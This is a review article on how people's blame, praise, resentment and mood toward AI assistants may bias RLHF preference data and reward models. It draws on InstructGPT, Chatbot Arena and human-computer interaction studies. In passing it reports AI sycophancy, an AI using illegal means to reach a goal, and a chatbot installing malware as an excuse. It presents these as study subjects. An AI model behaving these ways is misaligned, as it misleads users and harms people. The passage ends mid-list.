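# How human blame and praise toward AI assistants affect preference data

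## Preference data, and what it means to blame or praise an assistant

Preference data are records of which AI responses people judged better. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT collect thousands of these records and use them to train the assistant to write more responses like the ones people preferred. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a paid annotator, a voter on a public comparison site or an ordinary user. Each recorded judgement is a preference label.

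A woman who has lost the key to her own filing cabinet asks an assistant how to open it. One response says curtly that the assistant does not help people break into things. The other explains how to find the lock's code number and order a new key. She reads the first response as an accusation of theft and clicks on the second. She may have chosen it because it was more useful, which it plainly was. Her annoyance at the accusation may also have influenced her, in which case she might have made the same choice even if refusing had been right. The dataset keeps the request, the two responses and her choice, but not her reasons.

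The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context and time pressure among the things that shape preference judgements, and cautions against treating the labels as ground truth. Annoyance and gratitude may also shape these judgements.

### Where the labels come from

Paid annotators supply the best documented kind of label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors mostly ranked responses to requests that OpenAI's customers had typed, so they had to infer what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could get this wrong. A contractor who judges replies to someone else's request is a third-party rater, whereas the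 woman with the filing cabinet is a first-party rater. Two contractors agreed on the better response about 73% of the time. Influences other than quality could explain some of the disagreement, though reasonable people also disagree about quality itself.

A paid rater can also be a first-party rater. In the *Example RLHF guidelines* of Mercor, a company that supplies training data, the annotator writes a prompt, submits it to the model and then ranks the responses. It is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. Lambert raises it in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and credits it to John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper. The worry is sycophancy, in which an assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. But the two jobs are hard to separate in a conversation of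 several turns, which cannot easily continue unless the person holding it picks a response at each turn.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects votes from the public and uses them to rank models publicly. Visitors type any request they like and read answers from two models, whose names stay hidden until after the vote. They can pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. All voters are first-party raters, and they get no instructions. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explained that they chose comparisons over scores because they could not hold so many strangers to one grading rubric. About 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024, and the total had passed 3 million by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared.

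Arena also offers evidence that a vote depends on the voter's state as well as the answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; such votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The rise also appeared within individual voters over time, so the arrival of fussier voters does not explain it. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Choosing between two answers seems to protect a label from this drift, because a rising standard counts against both answers alike. It does not protect the label from resentment at one answer's tone, because that resentment counts against only that answer.

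Ordinary users also give feedback inside the products. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses to one request and asks the user to pick. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users know best what they meant by their own request, but nobody pays them to be careful or checks their work. More often a product shows one response with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside it, and most users press neither. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that in Meta's assistant, where users can leave a heart on a message, about 0.1% of the model's messages get one.

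Finally, a developer can ask another language model to choose the better response. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) attributes the appeal of these LLM judges to their low cost and treats them as a scalable way to approximate human preferences. An LLM judge has no personal stake in the user's problem, but if it approximates human preferences well, it may well reproduce their distortions.

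### From labels to a trained assistant

InstructGPT is still the standard illustration of how labels shape a model's behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained the language model to imitate them. They then used preference labels in three steps.

OpenAI first gathered rankings of four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses produced 36 pairs, and a response that annoyed the rater enough to finish last was the loser in eight of them.

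The second step was to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single number, r, as the response's score. The link between scores and labels is a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,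 advises treating a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, not as an absolute measuring device.

A hypothetical example shows how an attitude could affect the scores. Suppose 100 people compare a helpful response with a curt refusal, and 60 would choose the helpful one on its merits. The score gap that fits a 60–40 split is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the refusal's tone irritates another 13 people into switching to the helpful one, the split becomes 73–27 and the fitted gap rises to about 1.0. The formula has one score per response and no separate term for irritation, so those 13 choices affect the scores in the same way as the other 60.

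If the 13 had switched in both directions at random, an even contest would have stayed even. A tendency that raters share does not cancel out, and reward models are good at learning what raters share. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by people in the group left out.

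In the third step the assistant practises against the reward model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. What the assistant maximises is roughly

r(response) − β × log(probability of the response now / probability before this step)

The second part, the KL penalty, discourages large changes from the assistant's starting behaviour, even when they would raise its score. OpenAI ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model therefore applied whatever it had learned from the contractors, whether good judgement or bad temper, to responses that no contractor ever saw.

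### Reactive attitudes

The woman's annoyance is an example of what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, which are feelings that respond to the good will, ill will or indifference a person sees in someone's conduct. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) considered whether it would still make sense to hold people responsible if every action had prior causes, and he approached the question through how much people mind about others' attitudes towards them. He observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but only in the second case do I feel a certain kind of resentment. Similarly, I feel gratitude towards someone who meant to benefit me, but not towards someone whose plans happened to do me good.

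Two points in Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" matter for preference data. The first is that the benefit or injury sometimes lies entirely in the attitude shown, as with good manners, rudeness or insult. Two refusals can withhold the same information and differ only in the attitude they show. The second is a distinction between pleas that soften resentment, such as "He didn't mean to" or "He couldn't help it", and facts that make a person an unsuitable target for resentment at all, such as being a small child. An assistant that declines because it lacks information is in effect offering a plea that softens resentment, while one that declines because it judges the request wrong has no such plea.

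Strawson contrasted two stances towards other people. In the participant stance, we treat them as parties to a relationship, whom we can quarrel with or thank. In the objective stance, we see them as people to manage, treat, cure or train. If we take a wholly objective stance towards someone, we can fight or negotiate with them but can only pretend to quarrel. We can adopt this stance even towards ordinary adults, to escape "the strains of involvement" or out of curiosity, but he thought we cannot keep it up for long.

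An engineer who trains an assistant takes the objective stance almost by definition. Raters are in a more awkward position because they grade output as third parties, but their instructions often draw them towards the first-party position by inviting them to imagine receiving it. For borderline cases in its final evaluations, OpenAI asked contractors which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defined a helpful answer as whichever one "you personally find more useful".

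Even without that nudge, raters would not be neutral just because they did not make the request themselves. Strawson used "resentment" for a person's reaction to their own treatment and "indignation" for "resentment on behalf of another", where the person's own interest and dignity are not at stake. He thought the two went together in any normal person, and that someone quick to resent slights but unmoved by the mistreatment of others would be a kind of moral solipsist. On this view, the woman with the cabinet may feel resentment, and a contractor who later reads her exchange may feel indignation for her. Which of the two affects labels more is an empirical question that Strawson's lecture does not settle.

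### Blaming an assistant and marking it down

A low mark need not be a sign of blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's distinction between blame and dispraise. To dispraise something is only to grade it, as a shopper does when judging one apple worse than another. A professor can write in a reference that a young philosopher writes badly without blaming the philosopher for it. The word "blame" also has a merely causal sense, as when a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour. Blaming in the proper sense means treating someone or something as answerable for bad conduct. A rater who marks down an answer because it gets a date wrong is dispraising it, while one who marks it down because the assistant was condescending, and holds that against the assistant, is blaming the assistant. Philosophers have written much less about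 praise, but rating an answer highly differs in a similar way from feeling grateful to whoever gave it.

Philosophers disagree about what blame consists of. Emotional theories, many of which descend from Strawson, identify it with feelings such as resentment, indignation or anger, while cognitive theories identify it with a judgement, for instance that someone has shown ill will. George Sher objected to emotional theories on the grounds that one can blame Nero for burning Rome and feel nothing. The dispute matters for preference data because, if people can blame an assistant without feeling angry, a study that measures only raters' anger will miss some of their blame.

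The effect also doesn't depend on whether an assistant can deserve blame. Hanna Pickard has argued that people can blame someone they know is not blameworthy, and a rater who is sure that software has no ill will might still blame an assistant. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), an early test of whether people actually blame machines, found that people blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree for bail decisions.

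It is hard to say how a response should fare without the blame. Manners are arguably part of quality, since a person has to read the answer, and a refusal to help a woman open her own cabinet deserves to lose. By how much depends on the rating standard. In its final evaluations, OpenAI told its contractors to put truth and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. Mercor's sample guidelines put helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness. A cautious refusal could therefore rightly win under OpenAI's order but lose under Mercor's. Arena has no standard, and Lambert's instructions define the better answer as the one the rater personally finds more useful, which makes it hard to say what would count as a mistaken label under them.

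For a given standard, we can compare the share of raters who would choose response A over response B if they applied only that standard with the share who actually choose A. The attitude effect is the part of the difference that comes from blame or praise of the assistant, rather than from haste, misreading or ignorance of the subject. The first questions are whether this effect exists and whether it consistently goes in one direction.

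The second question is whether a lean in the labels survives training. A reward model might fail to pick up a small lean. Developers also combine several signals, and one can counteract a lean in another. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI listed correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it weighs. But the optimisation step searches for whatever scores highest, so it could instead turn a slight lean into a pronounced habit in the assistant.

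## Evidence that people blame and praise machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran the best-known experiments on whether people treat computers as they treat one another. They proposed that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give enough social cues, a theory called "computers are social actors" (CASA). If the theory is right, a rater could judge a polite assistant leniently and a rude one harshly even while believing that neither has feelings.

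### Politeness, flattery and retaliation

People usually give kinder feedback on a teacher when the teacher asks for it than when a stranger does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people do the same for computers. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) later repeated the experiment and described its design. A desktop computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture and gave them a 12-question test. It then told everyone they had got the same eight answers right, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants rated the sessions on 21 scales, with adjectives such as "helpful", "competent" and "warm". Ten people answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

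All 30 participants were Stanford undergraduates who used computers regularly, and the program avoided anything that might suggest a personality, even the word "I". Still, participants who answered on the teaching computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who answered on the other computer gave the teaching computer 4.5. Scores in the first group also varied less from person to person, which the experimenters took as a sign of white lies.

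Users could be similarly less frank when they rate an assistant, because the thumbs-up button is in the same window as the assistant, like the questionnaire on the teaching computer. An annotator who rates a saved conversation is more like a participant in the other room, and might be franker.

People also seemed to respond well to flattery from computers. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people do a cooperative task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. People responded to flattery as positively as to praise they knew to be sincere. Lee (2008) ran a trivia game in which players knew that the computer might be wrong. The study compared factual feedback with and without compliments, and Lee reported results consistent with Fogg and Nass's. Cheng (2025) found that people are drawn to AI models that validate them, and argued that this gives developers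 an incentive to train for sycophancy.

An experiment on returning favours comes closest to labelling, because the participants made judgements for a machine. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 76 people search the web on a computer, which produced either very useful or mediocre information. The participants could then help a computer build a colour palette suited to human vision by comparing as many colours on the screen as they chose. Half stayed at the same computer and half moved to an identical one.

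Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average and were more accurate, while those who moved to another made 5.9. Among people who had received mediocre information, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation. Both of these groups had been let down equally, so a general bad mood is a poor explanation for the difference. Fogg and Nass had predicted that those who stayed would also do less work for the unhelpful computer, but the differences they reported were in accuracy and mood.

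Raters who retaliate by working carelessly would affect preference data differently from raters who share a dislike of one response. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters would choose one response on its merits, for a score gap of 0.41. If a tenth of all the raters stop reading and click at random, the expected split becomes 59–41 and the gap shrinks to 0.36. The reward model would still rank the responses in the right order.

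### Taking the credit and passing on the blame

People tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame something else for their failures, a pattern known as the self-serving bias. Moon and Nass (1998) and Moon (2003) found the same bias in people using computers. Users took the credit when a task went well and blamed the computer when it went badly. Moon also found that the bias weakened when users had previously told the computer personal things about themselves. *Users taking the blame?*, a 2023 article on service robots, suggests two reasons why people readily blame technology. They attribute success to skills that only humans have, and they readily believe that a machine has failed to meet their individual needs because it treats every user as "just a number".

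People can respond the same way to criticism from a machine. In *When the robot criticizes you*, 63 people learned a physical movement from a robot operated by a hidden person, and the robot then evaluated their attempts. Those who received a bad evaluation tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who received a good one took the credit. An AI assistant is in much the same position as that robot when it tells a user their essay is weak.

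But the bias doesn't always appear. In an experiment reported in *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), 202 Microsoft Office users did not consistently credit themselves and blame the software's built-in helpers, but they blamed the helpers more for failures when the helpers acted more autonomously. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they themselves were the human being judged. The researchers attributed this to a belief that AI has little autonomy.

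Beliefs about autonomy may also explain an apparently opposite result from the same year. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that used illegal means to reach a harmless goal set by a person, and they blamed the AI more than the person. The AI chose the means, so it was harder to see as a mere tool. If this explanation is right, raters would blame an assistant more for a long task in which it chose its own steps than for a single answer. But even a single answer can draw some blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people held AI systems responsible even when the systems only advised a human.

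The self-serving bias should mostly affect people who rate their own conversations, because a contractor rating someone else's conversation has no failure of their own to blame on the assistant. It should also affect single ratings more than comparisons. A user whose vague request produced useless code may press thumbs-down, but if the product offers two responses, the vague request will have affected both.

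### A failed replication

In 2022, Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts and keeping the two computer conditions but dropping the paper questionnaire. The average score was 5.7 whether people answered on the teaching computer or the other one. The earlier difference in how much the answers varied had also disappeared.

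This result deserves more weight than the original on sample size alone. The 1990s difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects. Still, a sample of 132 could miss a modest effect. Given the group sizes, a politeness effect of about 0.3 standard deviations remains possible, and that could matter in a dataset with thousands of ratings.

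Heyselaar pointed out another possible explanation for the null result. People may now assume that all computers are connected, in which case participants could have been polite in both rooms. Both groups did score close to the polite group in the original experiment, but a comparison between Dutch students in 2022 and Californian students thirty years earlier is weak evidence for this explanation.

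Heyselaar favors novelty as the explanation. Few people in the early 1990s had used a computer that behaved socially, but by 2022 a talking desktop program was no longer surprising. Heyselaar cites findings that people responded socially to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and to the voice assistant Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This division into new and old technology looks a little convenient, because it is not obvious why a chatbot would count as old in 2003.

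Whether conversational assistants bring the effect back depends partly on what caused it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in 2026, argues that they should, because language models are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If the social cues cause the effect, it should last as long as assistants converse like people. If novelty causes it, it should fade as users get used to assistants, and older and newer preference labels would contain different amounts of it. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, also from 2026, describes recent versions of the theory in which people may gradually develop separate social habits for machines. A rater with such habits might still react to an assistant's manner but judge it by different standards than a person's.

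Several studies found that people treat machines less socially than they treat humans. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* challenged the Stanford theory with an experiment in which people held a structured text conversation with a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to impress or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. These results are evidence against the strong claim that people treat computers just like people, but weaker evidence against the claim that raters' attitudes towards an assistant affect preference data. A rater who feels a tenth of the annoyance they would feel at a rude shop assistant might still change a close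 decision.

### Moral blame

Moral psychologists have also studied blame, a stronger reaction than politeness. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people each one of 12 versions of a story about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, from 1 to 7.

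Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the human did. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean this only figuratively, so they offered alternatives on the same screen, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants did not favour these more cautious wordings for the robot.

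Oddly, when people in the story fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed the robot when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer think that actual harm may lead people to look for a human to hold responsible. They warned that this pattern could teach machines that learn from human blame to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from a single story, and the difference in blame between the robot's harmful and harmless outcomes was only just significant when the robot knew of the danger and not significant when it did not.

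Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), who had earlier compared blame for AI and human bail decisions, studied disagreement between people about blame in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. In three studies with a total of 1,153 participants, an AI system either rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much blame fell on the AI, its developer and the organisation using it, and explained their ratings in their own words.

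The researchers could classify 993 of those explanations, some under more than one heading. In 417 cases, people pointed to the machine's own role or said it was to blame, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans and organisations involved. In 174 cases, people rejected blaming software and gave the AI almost no blame. People who saw the AI as a subordinate of its makers and users tended to blame it moderately. Many of them were among the 443 who said that humans built it or that it only followed its programming.

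After controlling for the story and the other headings, people who blamed the machine in their written answers rated its blame 1.8 points higher, and those who rejected the idea rated it 1.4 points lower. A statistical model that included these stances explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with about 3% without them. Some of that difference is circular, since a person who has just given the AI a high blame rating is likely to write that the AI is to blame. Still, people clearly disagreed about blaming the machine, so the attitude effect in a dataset could depend on who the raters are. If software engineers are more likely than the public to think of an AI as a program, a company that hired mostly engineers might see a smaller effect than one that collected votes from the public.

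People can hold a machine responsible without believing that it can suffer. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 26 entities. The participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about as low as a rock's, but they generally rated AI systems higher on moral responsibility than on having a mind. They held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

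### Punishment and spillover

Few researchers have studied whether people want to punish AI as well as blame it, according to a review in *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025). In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems that caused harm, although they doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence and thought it could at best reform the system. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

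Giving a thumbs-down takes almost no effort, so a user with even a weak wish to punish could act on it. It may also help change the assistant, which makes reform a more reasonable aim here than in the money game. Ungless and colleagues suggest giving people a structured way to express social disapproval of an AI, partly because this might improve the training data. But users press the same button whether they want to correct a mistake or get back at the assistant.

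People may also direct their anger at assistants that didn't cause it. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human personal assistant at work. The assistant either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. People who read about the misconduct thought worse of that assistant and of assistants of the same kind, chatbot or human, in general. The effect on opinions of the whole group was about equal for chatbots and humans.

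The second experiment, with 684 people, named the wrongdoer and asked for opinions of all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but one human's did not lower their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. A user who has had a bad experience with one company's assistant may therefore rate another company's more harshly. As with rising standards on Arena, this distrust should distort single ratings more than comparisons.

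### Resentment, habit or anger at the company

Researchers disagree about how to explain these reactions. In a 2000 review of their experiments, Nass and Moon called politeness towards computers "overlearned", meaning so practised that it happens without thought. They argued that neither deliberate social behaviour nor a belief that computers are like people could explain the results. The money game fits this view, since participants acted first and conceded the point about money later. Habit explains the blame studies less well, because people in them had time to think and wrote down reasons.

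Those studies provide some evidence that people hold reactive attitudes, in Strawson's sense, toward machines. Knowingly polluting the groundwater shows indifference to other people, and participants condemned a robot for it much as they condemned a person. But in the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, an AI that said it had rejected an applicant because she was a woman received no more blame than one that cited her lack of experience or gave no reason, though the developer and the company using it did receive more. People may doubt that a machine can be prejudiced. If so, their blame responds to only some signs of ill will. These studies also didn't measure resentment directly, and a blame rating of 6 out of 7 could express either anger or a cool judgement.

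Even real reactive attitudes may be a poor guide to how an assistant should behave. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that people often use such attitudes to enforce social expectations, including unfair ones. They cite a study in which men liked male robots that rejected morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. If labels contain such attitudes, an assistant with a female voice might learn to be more obliging than one with a male voice.

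Another possibility is that people who blame a machine are really angry at the company behind it. Some evidence seems to count against this. In Lima and colleagues' studies, people who blamed the machine also blamed its developer slightly more. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises related experiments by Joo, in which people blamed an AI more when it seemed to have a more human-like mind. They blamed the company less only if they had to divide up a fixed amount of blame. So people can blame the machine without blaming the company less. But this doesn't quite show that they are angry at the machine itself, because someone furious with a company might give high blame ratings to everything connected with it.

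These explanations matter for preference labels mainly because they predict different errors. A habit of politeness should raise ratings given in the assistant's own window but have little effect on a choice between two equally polite responses. General anger at a company should lower single ratings of its assistant but have little effect on a choice between two of its responses. Comparisons are also distorted by resentment at one response, or by anger at a company's policy if only one response follows it. In both cases the rater marks down the response that offended them, so the reward model gets the same label whether the rater was angry at the response or the company.

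Almost none of these studies collected preference labels for training. Participants filled in adjective scales, compared colours or assigned blame to fictional machines. In the blame studies, they judged the agent but did not choose between two of its answers, and a person can think badly of an assistant and still pick its answer as the more useful one. Lima and colleagues suggested testing whether people would keep using or cooperating with a real system after it failed them. These experiments make it plausible that irritation at a refusal's tone would change some raters' choices, but they do not show whether it would change 13 in 100, as in the earlier hypothetical example, or only 1 in 100.

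## How a rater's reaction gets into a label, and how to detect it

To see what a rater's annoyance or gratitude does to a label, we can split each response's score in two:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((qA − qB) + (aA − aB))

Here q is a response's quality under the current rating standard, and a is the rater's attitude toward the assistant for giving that response, negative for blame and positive for praise. In the earlier curt-refusal example, irritation turned a 60–40 split into 73–27. The quality gap was 0.41, and irritation added an attitude gap of 0.59, making the total about 1.0.

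### Why labels alone are not enough

Someone who has only the labels can calculate the total of 1.0 from the 73–27 split, but not how much of it comes from quality and how much from attitude. A quality gap of 1.0 and no irritation would produce the same split. So would a quality gap of −0.5 and an attitude gap of 1.5, in which case the refusal was the better response and lost because of resentment. Collecting more labels would make the total more precise but wouldn't help separate the two parts.

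Comparing raters can help a developer spot an unusually touchy one, but it can't distinguish touchiness that all the raters share from low quality in the responses. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, gave each rater a number for how strongly they favour some visible attribute of a response, such as its length, and added that number to the response's score. They proved that the votes determine the differences between raters' numbers, as long as the raters' comparisons overlap enough, but not the average. Suppose the votes show that one rater penalises an accusing tone by a point more than another does. The penalties could be 1.5 and 0.5, but they could just as well be 1 and 0, with accusing responses half a point lower in quality.

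Even this requires knowing who cast each vote, which few public datasets record. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that choices between two responses cannot reveal hidden types of rater, and that developers would need rankings of three or more to find them.

The same difficulty arises whenever we infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treated behaviour as the product of two unknowns, what a person wants and how they go about getting it. They showed that any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of the person's planning. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this, because for every sensible explanation there is another about as simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it. When a rater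 keeps choosing clear answers, we need an assumption about people to rule out that the rater prefers unclear ones, because the choices fit both explanations. Separating an answer's quality from the rater's attitude likewise requires something besides the labels, such as an experiment or an explicit standard.

### Routes into the label

Some raters may deliberately let their reaction affect the label. A user can know that an answer was adequate and still press thumbs-down to tell the assistant off, just as players in the money game paid to punish a computer. Praise can also be deliberate. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for language generation, reports that people who train learning agents in simple environments give much more positive than negative feedback. This can steer an agent away from its goal, presumably because it can keep collecting praise without reaching the goal.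 Such generosity should mostly affect single ratings.

Perhaps more often, raters do not notice that their reaction is affecting their labels. In a halo effect, a general liking or dislike influences judgements of particular qualities, so a rater who finds an answer insulting may also come to think it less accurate. The rater's label then reflects that dislike, even though the rater sincerely means it as a judgement of quality.

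*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports signs of this from an early study. The researchers had crowdworkers check responses for ten kinds of error, and planted some responses that the same model had written for a different request. The planted responses were irrelevant, but that didn't make them false or self-contradictory, and the instructions told the workers to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms. The workers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. The researchers suspected that people form a first impression of a response and then find errors to match it.

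They also tested tone, using hidden instructions to make the models answer either cautiously or with authority. The researchers checked a sample of 300 responses for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that this check found, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. More assertive answers also got higher overall quality ratings (correlation 0.68). These experiments show that the manner of an answer affects judgements of its accuracy. They are weaker evidence about blame and praise, because a confident tone can persuade people that a speaker is an expert without making them like the speaker.

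A rater's reaction gets into a label more easily when the criterion is vague. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If an annotator takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the label should record whether they felt comforted, and their gratitude for the comfort is almost impossible to tell apart from a judgement of quality.

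Narrower instructions leave less room for a rater's reaction. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for which Nvidia's annotators had to prioritize following the request, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They were also told to count irrelevant material against a response. If a question rested on a false premise, they were to prefer the response that pushed back, even if they disliked seeing users contradicted, though some may not have followed this instruction.

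A rater's reaction also depends on beliefs about what the model could have done, which work much like the pleas Strawson discussed. "I can't open that file" sounds like a fair excuse to a rater who thinks the assistant had no access to the file, and like laziness to one who thinks it had access.

No experiment on assistants isolates this exactly, but *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports one on self-driving cars. One group of participants first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then chose between pairs of simulated clips, all of legal driving, in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). If we picked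 one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about 65% of the time.

The clips were the same for everyone, so their quality cannot explain the difference. The result is still fragile, because the researchers kept 46 people per group from an original 259 participants, used only answers given with extreme confidence, and found no difference between the group with no video and either of the others. The study also concerned competence, not blame. People who had seen the crash may just have doubted that the car could complete the faster manoeuvre again.

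Expectations can also come from marketing. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concluded that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. An LLM judge scored participants' work higher when they had used a better tier of model, but how the researchers presented the model made no detectable difference to those scores. A user who expects brilliance may therefore resent an ordinary answer that another user would welcome.

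### Mood and working conditions

Finally, a rater may bring a reaction from somewhere else. Annotators work shifts, often for contractors, and some of the material they read is distressing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, proposed a framework for studying how this might change their labels. They let a response's score depend on the rater's state, s, which covers mood, attention and self-regulation:

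P(A preferred to B, in state s) = sigmoid(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

Developers do not know s, so the reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states that raters were in. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in an unusual state that raises A's chance of winning by δ, the average rises by f × δ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a state that affects 20% of labels and raises A's chance by 15 percentage points. The average rises by three points, so an even contest becomes 53–47 and the fitted score gap goes from zero to 0.12.

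A three-point shift shared across labels does not disappear in a large dataset. With 10,000 independent labels on evenly matched pairs, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000, or half a percentage point, which is one sixth of the shift. Collecting more labels reduces the standard error but not the shift. If each label were instead affected by an independent random mood, equally likely to raise or lower the chance of choosing A by 15 points, the moods would cancel out and the average would usually land within a point of 50%. When one response is better, such moods shrink its lead, as careless clicking does, but do not reverse it.

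A mood can also affect one team of raters and not the rest, for example when 200 people share a manager and a bad week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics for this case. If labels within a group of n have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of labels falls by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9. Our 10,000 labels would then be equivalent to about 480 independent ones, and the sampling error would grow to 2.3 points, so the same three-point shift would be much harder to detect.

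Their hypothesis about its direction concerns comfort more than anger. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain come to favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate without conditions and put off practical advice. They make five predictions:

- An annotator's preference for such responses grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing material.
- Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
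- Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, differ most on those same emotional prompts.
- On such prompts, affected models validate far more than they redirect.
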